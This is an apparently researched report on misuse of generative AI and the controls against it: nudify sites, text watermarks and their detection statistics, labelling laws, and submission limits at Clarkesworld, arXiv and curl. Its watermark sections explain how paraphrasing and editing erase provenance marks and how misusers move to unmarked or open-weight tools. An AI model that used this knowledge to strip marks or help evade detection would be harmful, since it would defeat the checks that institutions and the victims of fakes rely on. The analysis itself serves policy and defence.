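*The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025) describes the first case, *Australia clamps downs on 'nudify' sites used for AI-generated child abuse* (Al Jazeera, 2025) describes the second, and *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (TechSpot, 2026) describes the third.

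Traffic figures give no sign that the industry shrank. In October 2025, the month of the Italian order, Clothoff's main domain had 1.98 million visits, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025, according to Indicator. The order covered only Italy, so worldwide traffic is weak evidence of its effect there. Ten leading sites together had more than 10 million visits that month. A year later, the ten most popular had over 38 million, according to research by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The two groups may have chosen and measured the sites differently, so the totals can't be compared precisely, but a fall is unlikely.

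The researchers checked on the afternoon of the EU ban's first day, which is too early to judge it. The ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. More than six million of October's visits came from the EU, so a site that withdrew only from the EU would keep most of its audience.

Platforms help nudifiers find customers by running their adverts. Meta announced in June 2025 that it was building technology to detect these adverts. Yet Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found 11,336 of them on its platforms since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7 per cent, but the adverts had already reached millions of users. At least 5,909, about 52 per cent, promoted sites or came from publishers that Indicator had previously identified to Meta. A list of banned sites and publishers could have stopped those before they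 ran, without software to judge the pictures. Meta responded that criminals keep adapting their tactics. But Meta earns money from each advert until it removes it, so it has little financial incentive to act quickly. It has, however, blocked searches for "nudify" and sued one provider, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*.

Companies that provide services to websites can also act. Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Among Infrastructure Providers Serving Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026) describes a study of 88 sites that host AI-generated intimate images, mostly of famous women. Five companies, led by Cloudflare, dominated the supply of services such as hosting, domain names and email to these sites. If those companies enforced their own terms, the sites would have to find new providers, which is harder than reposting an image. Google replied that it could not investigate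 without the names of the sites.

A ban on the tool can also be too broad. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology this year, and xAI sued to block it. Techdirt, though critical of such apps, agrees with xAI that the law covers far too much and is probably unconstitutional. The EU rule leaves room for general image generators. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that a provider may sell one in the EU if it has adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, against making nudified images. Regulators will have to decide what counts as adequate, and Grok, whose safeguards failed in tests, would be a difficult first case.

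## Can tools mark their output so that institutions recognise it?

A platform that receives a new picture has to guess whether software made it, but the company that runs the generator already knows. If the company marks each output and the platform can read the mark, the platform no longer has to guess. This works only if institutions check for marks, and only for tools that add them.

A mark shows only that a particular tool made or processed something, which is rarely enough to establish misuse. X could recognise the pictures that Grok posted there without a mark, and a mark would not have shown whether the women in them had consented.

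### Watermarks, metadata, labels and logs

Companies have four main ways to record where content came from. A watermark is a pattern of slight changes to the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file and signed so that anyone can check which company issued it. Most large companies follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls these records Content Credentials. A visible label is a notice that people can read. A developer can also keep a log of its past outputs and search it for a match.

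| Method | Where the record is | What defeats it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | In the pixels, sound or words | Heavy editing and, for text, paraphrase or translation | Anyone with access to the detector |
| Provenance metadata | Attached to the file | A screenshot, re-saving or conversion to another format | Anyone with suitable software |
| Visible label | On or beside the content | Cropping, or reposting without the label | Anyone who sees it |
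| Log of outputs | On the developer's servers | Deletion of the log, or heavy rewriting | The developer |

Logging the output doesn't require changing it, but the developer has to store what its customers generate. A company that deletes its records after 30 days could not recognise an essay handed in two months later. Text is the hardest material to mark because people copy and paste it, which leaves any metadata behind.

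### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that much later work builds on. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Before each choice, the generator applies a fixed rule to the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a favoured "green" list, which contains a share γ of the vocabulary, and a "red" list. The generator then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, which multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ.

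With δ = 2 that factor is about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model now picks the green one 88 per cent of the time. But if "Obama" has a 99.9 per cent probability of following "Barack", the model still writes "Obama" more than 99 per cent of the time, even when that word is red. The watermark therefore mainly affects choices between words of similar probability. Readers notice no pattern, because the lists change depending on the preceding token.

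The detector applies the same rule to rebuild the lists, without needing the model. It counts the green tokens, g, among the T tokens of the text. Text by someone with no knowledge of the lists should contain about γT green tokens, so the detector computes how far the count exceeds that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. For 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, chance gives 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of about 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens therefore has z = 30/7.07 = 4.24, which implies that unmarked text would score this high about once in 90,000 cases. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z-score produces more false positives than its stated rate. An exact calculation for this example gives about one in 75,000.

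Repetition can also cause a false positive. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written text that repeats the name 40 times gains 40 green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair of tokens only once.

With the threshold set at z = 4, for a theoretical false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, the detector caught 98.4 per cent of watermarked passages of about 200 tokens. Most of the passages it missed were predictable ones where the model had little choice of words, including some that the model had memorised from human writing.

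The test controls false positives better than the style-based detectors that universities have used. Its false positive rate follows from the random lists, which have no connection with a writer's vocabulary or first language. With a rate of one in 75,000, a university checking 9,500 honest essays would have about a one in eight chance of flagging at least one, compared with 95 wrong flags in the earlier example. This rate applies only to text that never passed through the marked tool. The test also cannot detect text from an unmarked tool.

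A watermark doesn't show whether an AI wrote a text or only polished it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that text can carry the mark because someone used Claude to proofread or translate it. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) gives the example of press releases that a person drafted and Claude tidied up. Watermark detectors therefore have the same problem with polished essays as style-based detectors. OpenAI had a text watermark in 2024 but held it back, and The Decoder (2024) reported that one of its concerns was unfairness to non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

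### What editing does to the signal

OpenAI announced a text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's test results. The detector found the mark in about 80 per cent of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95 per cent of those of 400 tokens. It found the mark substantially less often in mathematics, where there are fewer ways to phrase a step.

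These figures assume a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the same as in the earlier university example and about 900 times the rate of one in 90,000 above. A stricter threshold would reduce false positives but also lower the detection rates.

Editing quickly weakens the mark. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese newspaper article (樊, 2026), reports that in OpenAI's results for 400-token passages, detection fell from 92 per cent to 66 per cent after synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, and to 17 per cent after they replaced a quarter.

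Replacing words weakens the mark partly because the words the tool favours depend on the words before them, so each replacement also disrupts the mark in the words that follow. If the rule uses one preceding token, randomly replacing a quarter of the tokens leaves 0.75², or 56 per cent, of the pairs intact. If it uses four, only 0.75⁵, or 24 per cent, of the five-token sequences remain intact. A longer context reduces the problem of repeated phrases but makes the mark more fragile.

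A stronger signal would survive more editing but restrict the model's choice of words more. Newer methods reduce this restriction by balancing the bias across secret keys. In 樊's simplified example, a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 per cent and half lower it to 30, so the average stays at 50. Each key still changes the odds, and textGrain sets a limit on that change.

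Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, says watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts, though critics argue that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens after discussing it with the major providers. OpenAI found no meaningful loss on its benchmarks. For misuse, the bigger problem is that paraphrasing weakens the mark, and the humanizers described earlier automate paraphrasing.

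### Which tools add marks

Adoption of marking tools grew quickly in 2026. Simons (2026) explains in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that Claude's text watermark builds on SynthID-Text, a method published by Google DeepMind. Anthropic marks text from its supported models worldwide and attaches Content Credentials to files such as PNG and JPEG images. OpenAI is more cautious with text. It planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text only in the EU, but lets business customers elsewhere turn on the watermark through its API. OpenAI has combined Content Credentials with SynthID watermarks in its images since May.

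Search Engine Journal reports that Google marks text from the Gemini app and website and that OpenAI added SynthID to supported audio on 31 July. Google also named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners in making watermarks work across companies' systems.

Far fewer people can use the detectors than can use the tools. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* describes a free tool that anyone can use to check a file for Claude's credentials, but the tool does not check text. Anthropic gives its text detector to eligible organisations, including educational ones, fact-checkers and regulators. OpenAI limits its own to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of errors. An instructor who wanted to check one essay against all the major models would need several detectors, each with its own chance of a false positive.

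A reason besides accuracy to restrict a detector is that anyone who could run it freely could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. Kirchenbauer and colleagues noted that a developer can either publish the watermarking rule, so that every platform can test for the mark, or keep the rule secret, which makes deliberate removal harder.

Open-weight models pose a more basic problem. Developers can add Google's SynthID watermark to text from models they run themselves by passing a configuration to the software that generates the text. This requires no retraining, but a fraudster can leave the configuration out.

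### Whether platforms show the marks

A mark helps the public only if the platform reads it and tells users. In 2025, Indicator posted AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30 per cent of the posts. The Washington Post uploaded a fake video to eight platforms that October, and only YouTube gave users any sign that it was artificial. Both tests came before this year's legal duties, so they may understate current performance, but they show how little the platforms did voluntarily.

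Platforms may also lose money by labelling. Uuk relays a point from Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge that engagement drops significantly once people know something is AI-generated. This would give a company that sells advertising a reason to make its labels hard to notice.

Labels can mislead even when the mark is correct. In May 2024 Meta began putting "Made with AI" on pictures whose files carried industry-standard signs of AI use. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs that they had retouched, for instance by removing a small blemish with an AI tool in Adobe's Photoshop. The metadata correctly recorded that an AI tool had edited the file, but the wording of Meta's label implied that AI had made the picture. Meta changed the label to "AI info" in July, and in September it moved the notice for pictures that AI had only edited into a menu. That reduced false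 accusations against photographers but also made the notice easier to miss on photographs that AI had altered in an important way.

Labels that depend on the publisher's honesty work poorly in politics. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 per cent did not disclose it. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could count only videos they recognised as AI-made. Some of the videos used AI in place of stock footage, which is much less deceptive than inventing a speech by an opponent.

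### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and an amending regulation gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Ball 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

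Visible labels are a separate duty from machine-readable marking. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), lists deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest among the content that people must label clearly. Ball objects that machine-readable marks do little for ordinary people, who cannot see them and mostly have no access to a detector.

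A voluntary code sets out how to comply with the legal duty to mark output. On 18 November, the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which makes Grok, was not listed. Resemble AI was the only one listed of the six voice-cloning companies whose products Consumer Reports tested. The duty applies whether or not a company signs, but a company that ignores its consent checks may also be slow to add marks.

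Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that the state postponed the act from 1 January to 2 August 2026. According to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), the act requires providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users to offer a free detection tool. The tool must cover images, video and audio, but need not cover text.

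From 1 January 2027, the same bill will require large platforms to look for standard provenance data in the files they receive and show users whether a file was generated or altered, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). Platforms must let users see the data instead of removing it. This addresses the gap that the audits found, though it will not restore metadata stripped before upload.

### Why a missing mark proves nothing

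An unmarked text or picture may be genuine, or it may come from a tool that adds no marks, a model released before its developer began marking, or a tool that adds marks but whose output somebody has since edited. Anthropic says a passage may also be too short for a reliable signal.

Suppose that AI wrote 300 of 1,000 essays, and that half of those came from a tool with a watermark. If the detector finds 66 per cent of the marked essays after light editing, it catches 99 AI-written essays and misses 201. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it finds no mark in 693 of the 700 human essays. An essay without a detected mark then has a 22 per cent chance of being AI-written, down from 30 per cent before the check.

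A missing mark would mean much more if every generator added one and nobody could remove it. If the detector found 95 per cent of all AI-written essays, the chance that an unmarked essay was AI-written would fall to 2 per cent. Open-weight models make such universal, permanent marking unlikely, and the people with most to hide have the most reason to use those models. A journal that accepted unmarked western blots as genuine would catch a careless author who used a commercial chatbot, but would accept fakes from a paper mill that runs its own generator.

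## Can an institution protect itself without detecting AI?

An institution often can't reliably tell how a submission was made. Marks identifying AI output go missing, and style-based detectors struggle with text that a person wrote and AI polished. But some controls work the same way whether or not the misuser used AI, such as a company's call-back, a journal's request for raw data or a bank's hold on a payment. Other institutions have tried to make abuse more expensive, limit how much each person can submit, or accept only evidence that is hard to fake.

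### Why cheap writing invites abuse

Someone who submits work for money compares the expected gain with the cost. If q is the chance of acceptance, R the reward, k the cost of producing the work and F any fee, submitting is worthwhile when

q × R > k + F

Before chatbots, writing a submission took several days. Now it takes almost no time, so even a submission with almost no chance can be worth sending. Suppose a magazine pays $600 for a story and a generated story has a 1 in 10,000 chance of acceptance. Each attempt is worth six cents on average, and a script can send hundreds. With a $1 fee, each attempt would lose money on average. A human writer with a 1 in 100 chance can expect $6 per story, so the same fee takes a sixth of her expected pay, and it shuts her out if she has no payment card the magazine accepts.

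A refundable deposit would cost her less, because she gets it back unless the editor decides that her story was spam. But the editor then has to detect spam, which is the problem the deposit was meant to avoid. Fees also do little against misusers with paying customers. Hindawi, the publisher with nearly 11,000 retracted papers, charged authors for publication, and paper mills could pass that cost on to their customers. A fee charged only on acceptance also gives the publisher a reason to accept papers.

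Ending a reward deters only people who were after the money. Limits and bans work only if the institution can tell people apart, since someone with ten accounts can submit twenty times under a cap of two.

| Control | How a misuser might get round it | Honest people it burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Fee or deposit | Passing the cost on to customers | People with little money or no suitable card |
| Submission limit | Using several accounts or co-authors | Unusually productive people |
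| Verified identity | Borrowing or buying an identity | People without documents, or with good reasons for anonymity |
| Vouching by a known member | Buying endorsements | Newcomers without contacts |
| Ending a reward | Submitting for reputation instead | People who relied on the income |
| Supervised or oral assessment | Sending an impostor or hiding a device | Anxious or disabled students, and those who live far away |

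Supervised assessment avoids the detection problem because the examiner watches the student do the work, but a 15-minute conversation about each of the 10,000 essays in the earlier university example would take 2,500 hours of staff time. A supervised exam also cannot replace a month-long research project, and an honest student who freezes in front of an examiner gets a lower mark.

### Clarkesworld

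*Clarkesworld* is a science fiction magazine that pays by the word and lets anyone submit a story for free. Its editor, Neil Clarke, used to ban about ten people in a typical month, mostly for plagiarism. He banned about 100 in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and more than 500 in the first 20 days of February, nearly all for machine-written stories. About 700 legitimate stories arrived in the same 20 days, and he closed submissions on 20 February.

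Clarke blamed people following online advice about making easy money with chatbots, not established writers. He considered charging fees, paying for an identity-checking service and blocking regions that sent a lot of spam. He rejected these ideas as too expensive or too likely to shut out new and foreign writers, on whom short fiction depends.

Clarke reopened submissions in March with his own software, which works somewhat like a spam filter, and he keeps its rules secret so that spammers cannot adapt. *Clarkesworld* therefore still relies on a form of detection. The magazine stayed free and open to newcomers, and the burden fell mainly on Clarke, who had to build and maintain the filter. Honest writers could not submit for about three weeks. Because the rules are secret, outsiders cannot check how many good stories the filter has held up since then.

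### arXiv

arXiv is the largest server for preprints, papers that researchers publish before peer review. Volunteer moderators check submissions for basic standards. On 31 October 2025 it announced, in *Attention Authors* (2025), that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A position paper argues for an opinion. According to 404 Media, arXiv explained that language models had made papers without new results fast and easy to write, and described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

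The rule leaves the checking to journals and conferences, so authors have to wait for a decision. The Stanford Digital Repository told Stanford's computer scientists that they could publish such papers there instead and get a permanent identifier immediately, but independent researchers have no university library to offer them the same.

arXiv has tightened its rules several times since then:

| From | Change |
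|---|---|
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author, and an academic email address is no longer enough |
| 11 February 2026 | Papers must be in English or come with a full English translation |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year ban |
| 1 October 2026 | Each submitter may send two papers a month and have three active at a time |

The January rule is hardest on newcomers. A student at a small university may have a valid email address but know nobody who publishes on arXiv. The language rule was not aimed at AI-written papers, and Physics Today (2026) reports that free translation software was a factor in the decision. The rule still drew more than 45 opposing comments within weeks, a record for arXiv.

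The one-year ban punishes carelessness rather than the use of AI. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, who sets the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence" of hallucinated output. According to 404 Media, examples are references to papers that do not exist and a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes. Such evidence should produce few false positives, but an author can avoid the ban by deleting leftover chatbot text and checking the references, however poor the paper is.

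None of this stopped submissions from growing. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and almost 9,000 resulting support tickets. arXiv introduced the October limit as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

The preprint server then received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 per cent. One month cannot show what would have happened without the limit, and the total is a poor measure anyway, because most of the growth could come from people who send one or two papers each. The share of submissions that moderators reject, or the time a good paper waits, would be better measures.

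The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. A group that mass-produces papers could do the same.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit restricts science to the time that volunteers can spare, although researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. The objection is strongest for people who produce good work faster. But authors also lose without a limit. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small group of authors sends many low-quality papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. The limit at least puts little burden on newcomers, who seldom have three papers ready in one month.

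### curl

curl is free software for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its founder, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. The project used to pay people who reported genuine security flaws through HackerOne, a platform for such reports. In September 2025 it was receiving three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Seven maintainers assessed them, and a single report could occupy several of them for hours or days. Most turned out not to describe a security problem.

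By then many reports were AI-written and wrong. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project eventually stopped paying for reports, and the programme closed on 1 February 2026.

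The poor reports did disappear, but probably not mainly because the payments ended. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, writes that after curl returned to HackerOne in March, the share of reports that described a real vulnerability recovered to 15–16 per cent, about its 2024 level. More of the remaining reports identified ordinary bugs. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, saw the same trend. A change at curl cannot explain the trend in those projects, so better AI tools are the more likely cause.

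The number of reports also kept rising. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg puts the May rate at more than one a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. About ten arrived each day for several days in October, according to his weekly email of 24 October.

Removing the reward did not limit the volume of reports, and neither did the effort of writing a good one. Producing a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, used to be one of the hardest parts of the work, but it now takes "a prompt or two", according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026). Maintainers can still run a reproducer to see whether the flaw is real, so asking for one filters out false reports. It no longer shows that the reporter put in any effort, so asking for one doesn't reduce the number of true reports.

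The project has since tried other ways to limit the work:

- It accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl summer of bliss*.
- Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where volunteers can help to assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw.
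- It now lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at once, whether or not they used AI.

Refusing submissions does more harm here than at a magazine, because a rejected story hurts its author, while an unreported flaw remains in software that billions of devices use. Everyone faced that risk during the July pause, but only paying customers could still get a report handled.

Stenberg no longer calls the reports slop. He writes that they are usually correct, though much too long, and that refusing them because AI found the flaws would leave users exposed. All of the hundreds of reports from the preceding few months involved AI to some extent, so a perfect AI detector would have flagged the correct reports along with the mistaken ones.

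AI tools still report ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, reported 45 vulnerabilities in one email in November. By Stenberg's email of 14 November, the maintainers had confirmed five and considered almost all the rest ordinary bugs. Anthropic had also recently found a high-severity flaw in curl. In May, Stenberg had dated the previous high-severity flaw to October 2023.

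According to Stenberg's email of 5 December, curl will merge code from more first-time authors in 2026 than in any earlier year, partly because AI gives people help and confidence. The limit on proposed changes has evidently not kept newcomers out, though it is only a few weeks old. Nobody has a similar count of the security researchers who stopped looking for flaws in curl when the payments ended. Those who depended on the money, perhaps because they live in countries where a modest reward is worth more, probably lost the most.

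### The people who never submit

Researchers can estimate a detector's false positive rate by running it on essays written before ChatGPT existed. A fee or an endorsement rule cannot be tested this way, because the people it wrongly stops never submit anything. A magazine has no record of a writer who could not afford its fee, and a researcher who finds no endorser may never tell arXiv. An institution can therefore turn away a good deal of honest work and still report zero false positives.

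Suppose 1,000 honest people want to submit work to a magazine. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent wrongly flags 10 of them, who may be able to appeal. A fee that puts off 5 per cent stops 50, and none of them complains or has a decision to appeal against. The fee could still be the better choice if each of those 50 loses little, for instance because another magazine takes free submissions. A student with a misconduct finding may lose much more, and unlike a writer put off by a fee, she has been accused of dishonesty.

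Institutions could measure some of this loss by comparing the share of first-time submitters, or of people without a university address, before and after a new rule. That comparison would be rough, because AI is also changing who submits. A random exemption would be better. arXiv could lift the limit for a random 1 per cent of submitters and have moderators judge their extra papers without knowing which ones they were. The share that passed would show how much acceptable work the limit keeps out. arXiv could test its endorsement rule the same way, by waiving it for a random group of new authors.

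## How should one choose between acting at the tool and acting at the institution?

Every control turns away some honest people along with the misusers, whether it is a chatbot's refusal or a magazine's fee. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff and estimate it with two ratios. The value ratio compares the harm that misuse does with the good that legitimate use does:

value ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

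The targetedness ratio compares what a control does to each:

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse / average effect on a caught use)

Multiplied together, they give the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a control does more good than damage when the product exceeds 1. (One sentence in the paper turns the second ratio upside down, but the formula fits the way the paper uses it.)

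Suppose an image generator receives one misuse request for every 1,000 legitimate ones, and each misuse does 500 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio is 0.5. Closing the generator blocks all misuse and all legitimate use, so its targetedness is 1. Multiplying the two gives 0.5, so closure destroys twice as much value as the harm it prevents. A filter that blocks 60 per cent of the misuse and 2 per cent of the legitimate requests has a targetedness of 30 and a product of 15, so it prevents 15 times as much harm as the value it destroys.

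This is the decision threshold for acting on a flag, applied to a whole tool. Writing it as ratios shows which terms displacement changes. If 70 per cent of the misusers the filter stops get the same picture elsewhere, the average effect on a caught misuse falls to 0.3 and the product to 4.5. If the honest users it stops can switch just as easily, they lose less too, and the product returns to 15.

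The estimate should also include effects on other people. Anderljung and Hazell cite researchers at Microsoft and Google who estimated that people would receive 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in filters. Spam filters are a control on misuse that makes email more useful to everyone.

### When to restrict the tool

Despite their general preference for acting later, Anderljung and Hazell name three conditions that strengthen the case for restricting capabilities.

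Restricting the tool is justified only if other measures are insufficient. For example, nuclear weapons are difficult to defend against and the threat of retaliation risks escalation, so governments try to keep the weapons from spreading.

Acting at the tool is justified only if the potential harm is high. Some tools, such as undressing apps, do more harm than good. Other tools are valuable on balance but could do such severe harm that a precise control is worth a large investment.

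The restriction also has to be targeted. Watermarks, output logs and account monitoring are more precise than refusing individual requests, and they often work best when the developer keeps the details secret, as speed cameras do when drivers don't know where they are.

Anderljung and Hazell apply the conditions to drug discovery software. In 2021 two researchers set such a system to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within hours it listed more than 40,000 on an ordinary laptop. A chemical attack causes severe harm that is difficult to limit, and a hosted system could hide toxic results from everyone except approved researchers. But the two researchers built their system from public data and software, so a host's filter would not stop someone who did the same. Anderljung and Hazell think controls on physical materials, such as requiring chemical suppliers to screen orders,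 probably matter more.

### What the tool adds

Restricting a tool can prevent only its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what misusers could already do with search engines, older software or a competitor's model. In a small experiment in 2018, a simple system that wrote phishing tweets for individual targets got about as many clicks as a human writer and worked much faster. The marginal risk of a later chatbot should be measured from that baseline. On biological weapons, *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026) cites some studies in which language models made dangerous knowledge easier to obtain and others that found no significant help.

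The marginal risk test can mislead when each company applies it only to itself. If five voice services would all clone Daniel's voice without his consent, each can truthfully say that its own marginal risk is close to zero, because a fraudster it refused would use one of the other four. Yet together the five supply the whole capability. The test is therefore a fair way to judge a rule for the whole market, but it doesn't do much to justify one company's decision to allow the cloning.

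Market-wide rules get harder to enforce as the number of developers grows. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3. They expect some countries to remain more permissive even if others require safeguards.

### Who should pay

A common principle in the economics of law is that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should bear its cost, because they then have a reason to prevent it. The American rule on unauthorised card charges roughly follows this principle.

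Suppose a voice company would have to spend $900, in staff time and lost customers, for each $4,000 fraud it prevented, while a bank would have to spend $300. Making the bank bear the loss gives it good reason to spend the $300, whereas making the voice company bear it would triple the cost of the same protection. Ruth could prevent the fraud for the price of a phone call, but only if she thinks of it while frightened, so "cheapest" has to mean the lowest cost per fraud actually prevented.

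The objection to acting at the institution is that the burden falls on people who gain nothing from the tool. Bank customers pay for checks against voice cloning, though most of them never use it. Universities pay for hearings, and volunteers at curl spend time reading AI-written bug reports, while toolmakers collect the subscription fees.

A government could require one party to act and another to pay, for example by charging AI companies a levy and passing the money to banks and universities. But honest subscribers would end up paying much of the levy, and developers who give their models away would contribute little. A flat levy would also give a careful company no advantage over a careless one. Making companies pay compensation for each fraud would reward care, but somebody would have to establish which tool made the fake voice, which usually requires a mark in the audio or a log at the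 company.

The principle can also go wrong by picking a single party when two could each take an inexpensive precaution. If a bank bears the whole loss, the voice company has no reason to add even a five-dollar check. Splitting the loss, as the British refund rule does between two banks, gives both parties a reason to act. The principle is more useful for deciding who should act than for deciding who should pay.

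### Two layers of control

Suppose that safeguards cover 60 per cent of the tools misusers choose and stop 80 per cent of the misuse there. Of the misusers they stop, 70 per cent move to a tool without safeguards and succeed. Out of 100 attempts, the safeguards stop 48, but 33.6 of those succeed elsewhere. Misuse falls by only 14.4 per cent, although the companies could truthfully report that they block 80 per cent of the misuse on their tools.

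The remaining 85.6 attempts reach an institution whose check stops half of them. That leaves 42.8, a total reduction of 57.2 per cent. With coverage c, effectiveness s, displacement d and an institution-level check that stops a share e of what arrives:

total reduction = 1 − (1 − c·s·(1 − d)) × (1 − e)

The result depends heavily on displacement:

| Share of stopped misusers who move elsewhere | Reduction from the tool's safeguards alone | Reduction with both controls |
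|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | 74% |
| 30% | 33.6% | 66.8% |
| 70% | 14.4% | 57.2% |
| 90% | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

The institution's check would stop 50 per cent of misuse by itself. The tool's safeguards would add 24 percentage points if no misusers switched to another tool, and about 7 if 70 per cent did.

These figures assume that the two controls fail independently, but the controls may catch the same people. The 14.4 misusers who give up are probably among the least determined, and the institution might have caught all of them anyway. In that case the total reduction would be only 50 per cent, and the safeguards would add nothing. If the institution would have missed all 14.4, the total would be 64.4 per cent. Tool-level safeguards are therefore most useful when they stop people the institution would miss.

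The two controls can also interfere with each other. Suppose that the safeguarded tools mark their output and the institution recognises every mark but has no other check. Without refusals, it would catch all 60 attempts made with those tools. With refusals, 14.4 misusers give up, 33.6 move to unmarked tools, and the institution catches the remaining 12, so the two controls together stop only 26.4. The example overstates how well marks work, since some misusers would remove them or avoid the tools that add them. Still, a developer that can identify misusers should consider whether refusing them immediately is better than helping an institution or investigator to catch them.

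### How much misuse moves elsewhere

Nobody has measured displacement well for AI misuse. The best figures come from British payments, where growth in scams paid abroad could have offset between none and about 53 per cent of the estimated fall in domestic losses after the refund rule. Some fraud may also have moved by other routes.

For AI services, the evidence comes mostly from single cases, such as the operator who gave virologists unauthorised access to Claude and returned within days of being banned. Traffic to the leading "nudifier" sites appears to have grown despite action against some of them, but this growth does not show where the users of any one site went.

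Such cases probably exaggerate displacement, because misusers who return can be noticed and those who give up cannot. Switching tools takes effort, so a paper mill with paying customers is more likely to look for another generator than a pupil who tried an undressing app after seeing an advert. Some of those who switch will get worse results from the next tool, which also reduces the harm.

Companies could measure displacement better when they change their safeguards. If one voice service introduced a strict consent check, its competitors could count the new accounts that tried to clone the same voices in the following weeks. The companies would have to share that data, which raises privacy problems, and they would still miss anyone who switched to an open-weight model.

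### Ordering synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a supplier, which makes the physical molecules. Some researchers need sequences from dangerous pathogens, for instance to develop vaccines. In a case of misuse, the supplier is the institution that receives the output, and its check works the same way whether the sequence came from an AI system or a public database. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key point for intercepting misuse.

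A pathogen that has begun to spread cannot be recalled the way a bank can sometimes recall a payment, so waiting for more facts is much more dangerous here than with a suspicious essay. This is a reason for both the AI developer and the DNA supplier to screen. The developer can refuse dangerous help at the design stage, and the supplier can examine the order and the customer.

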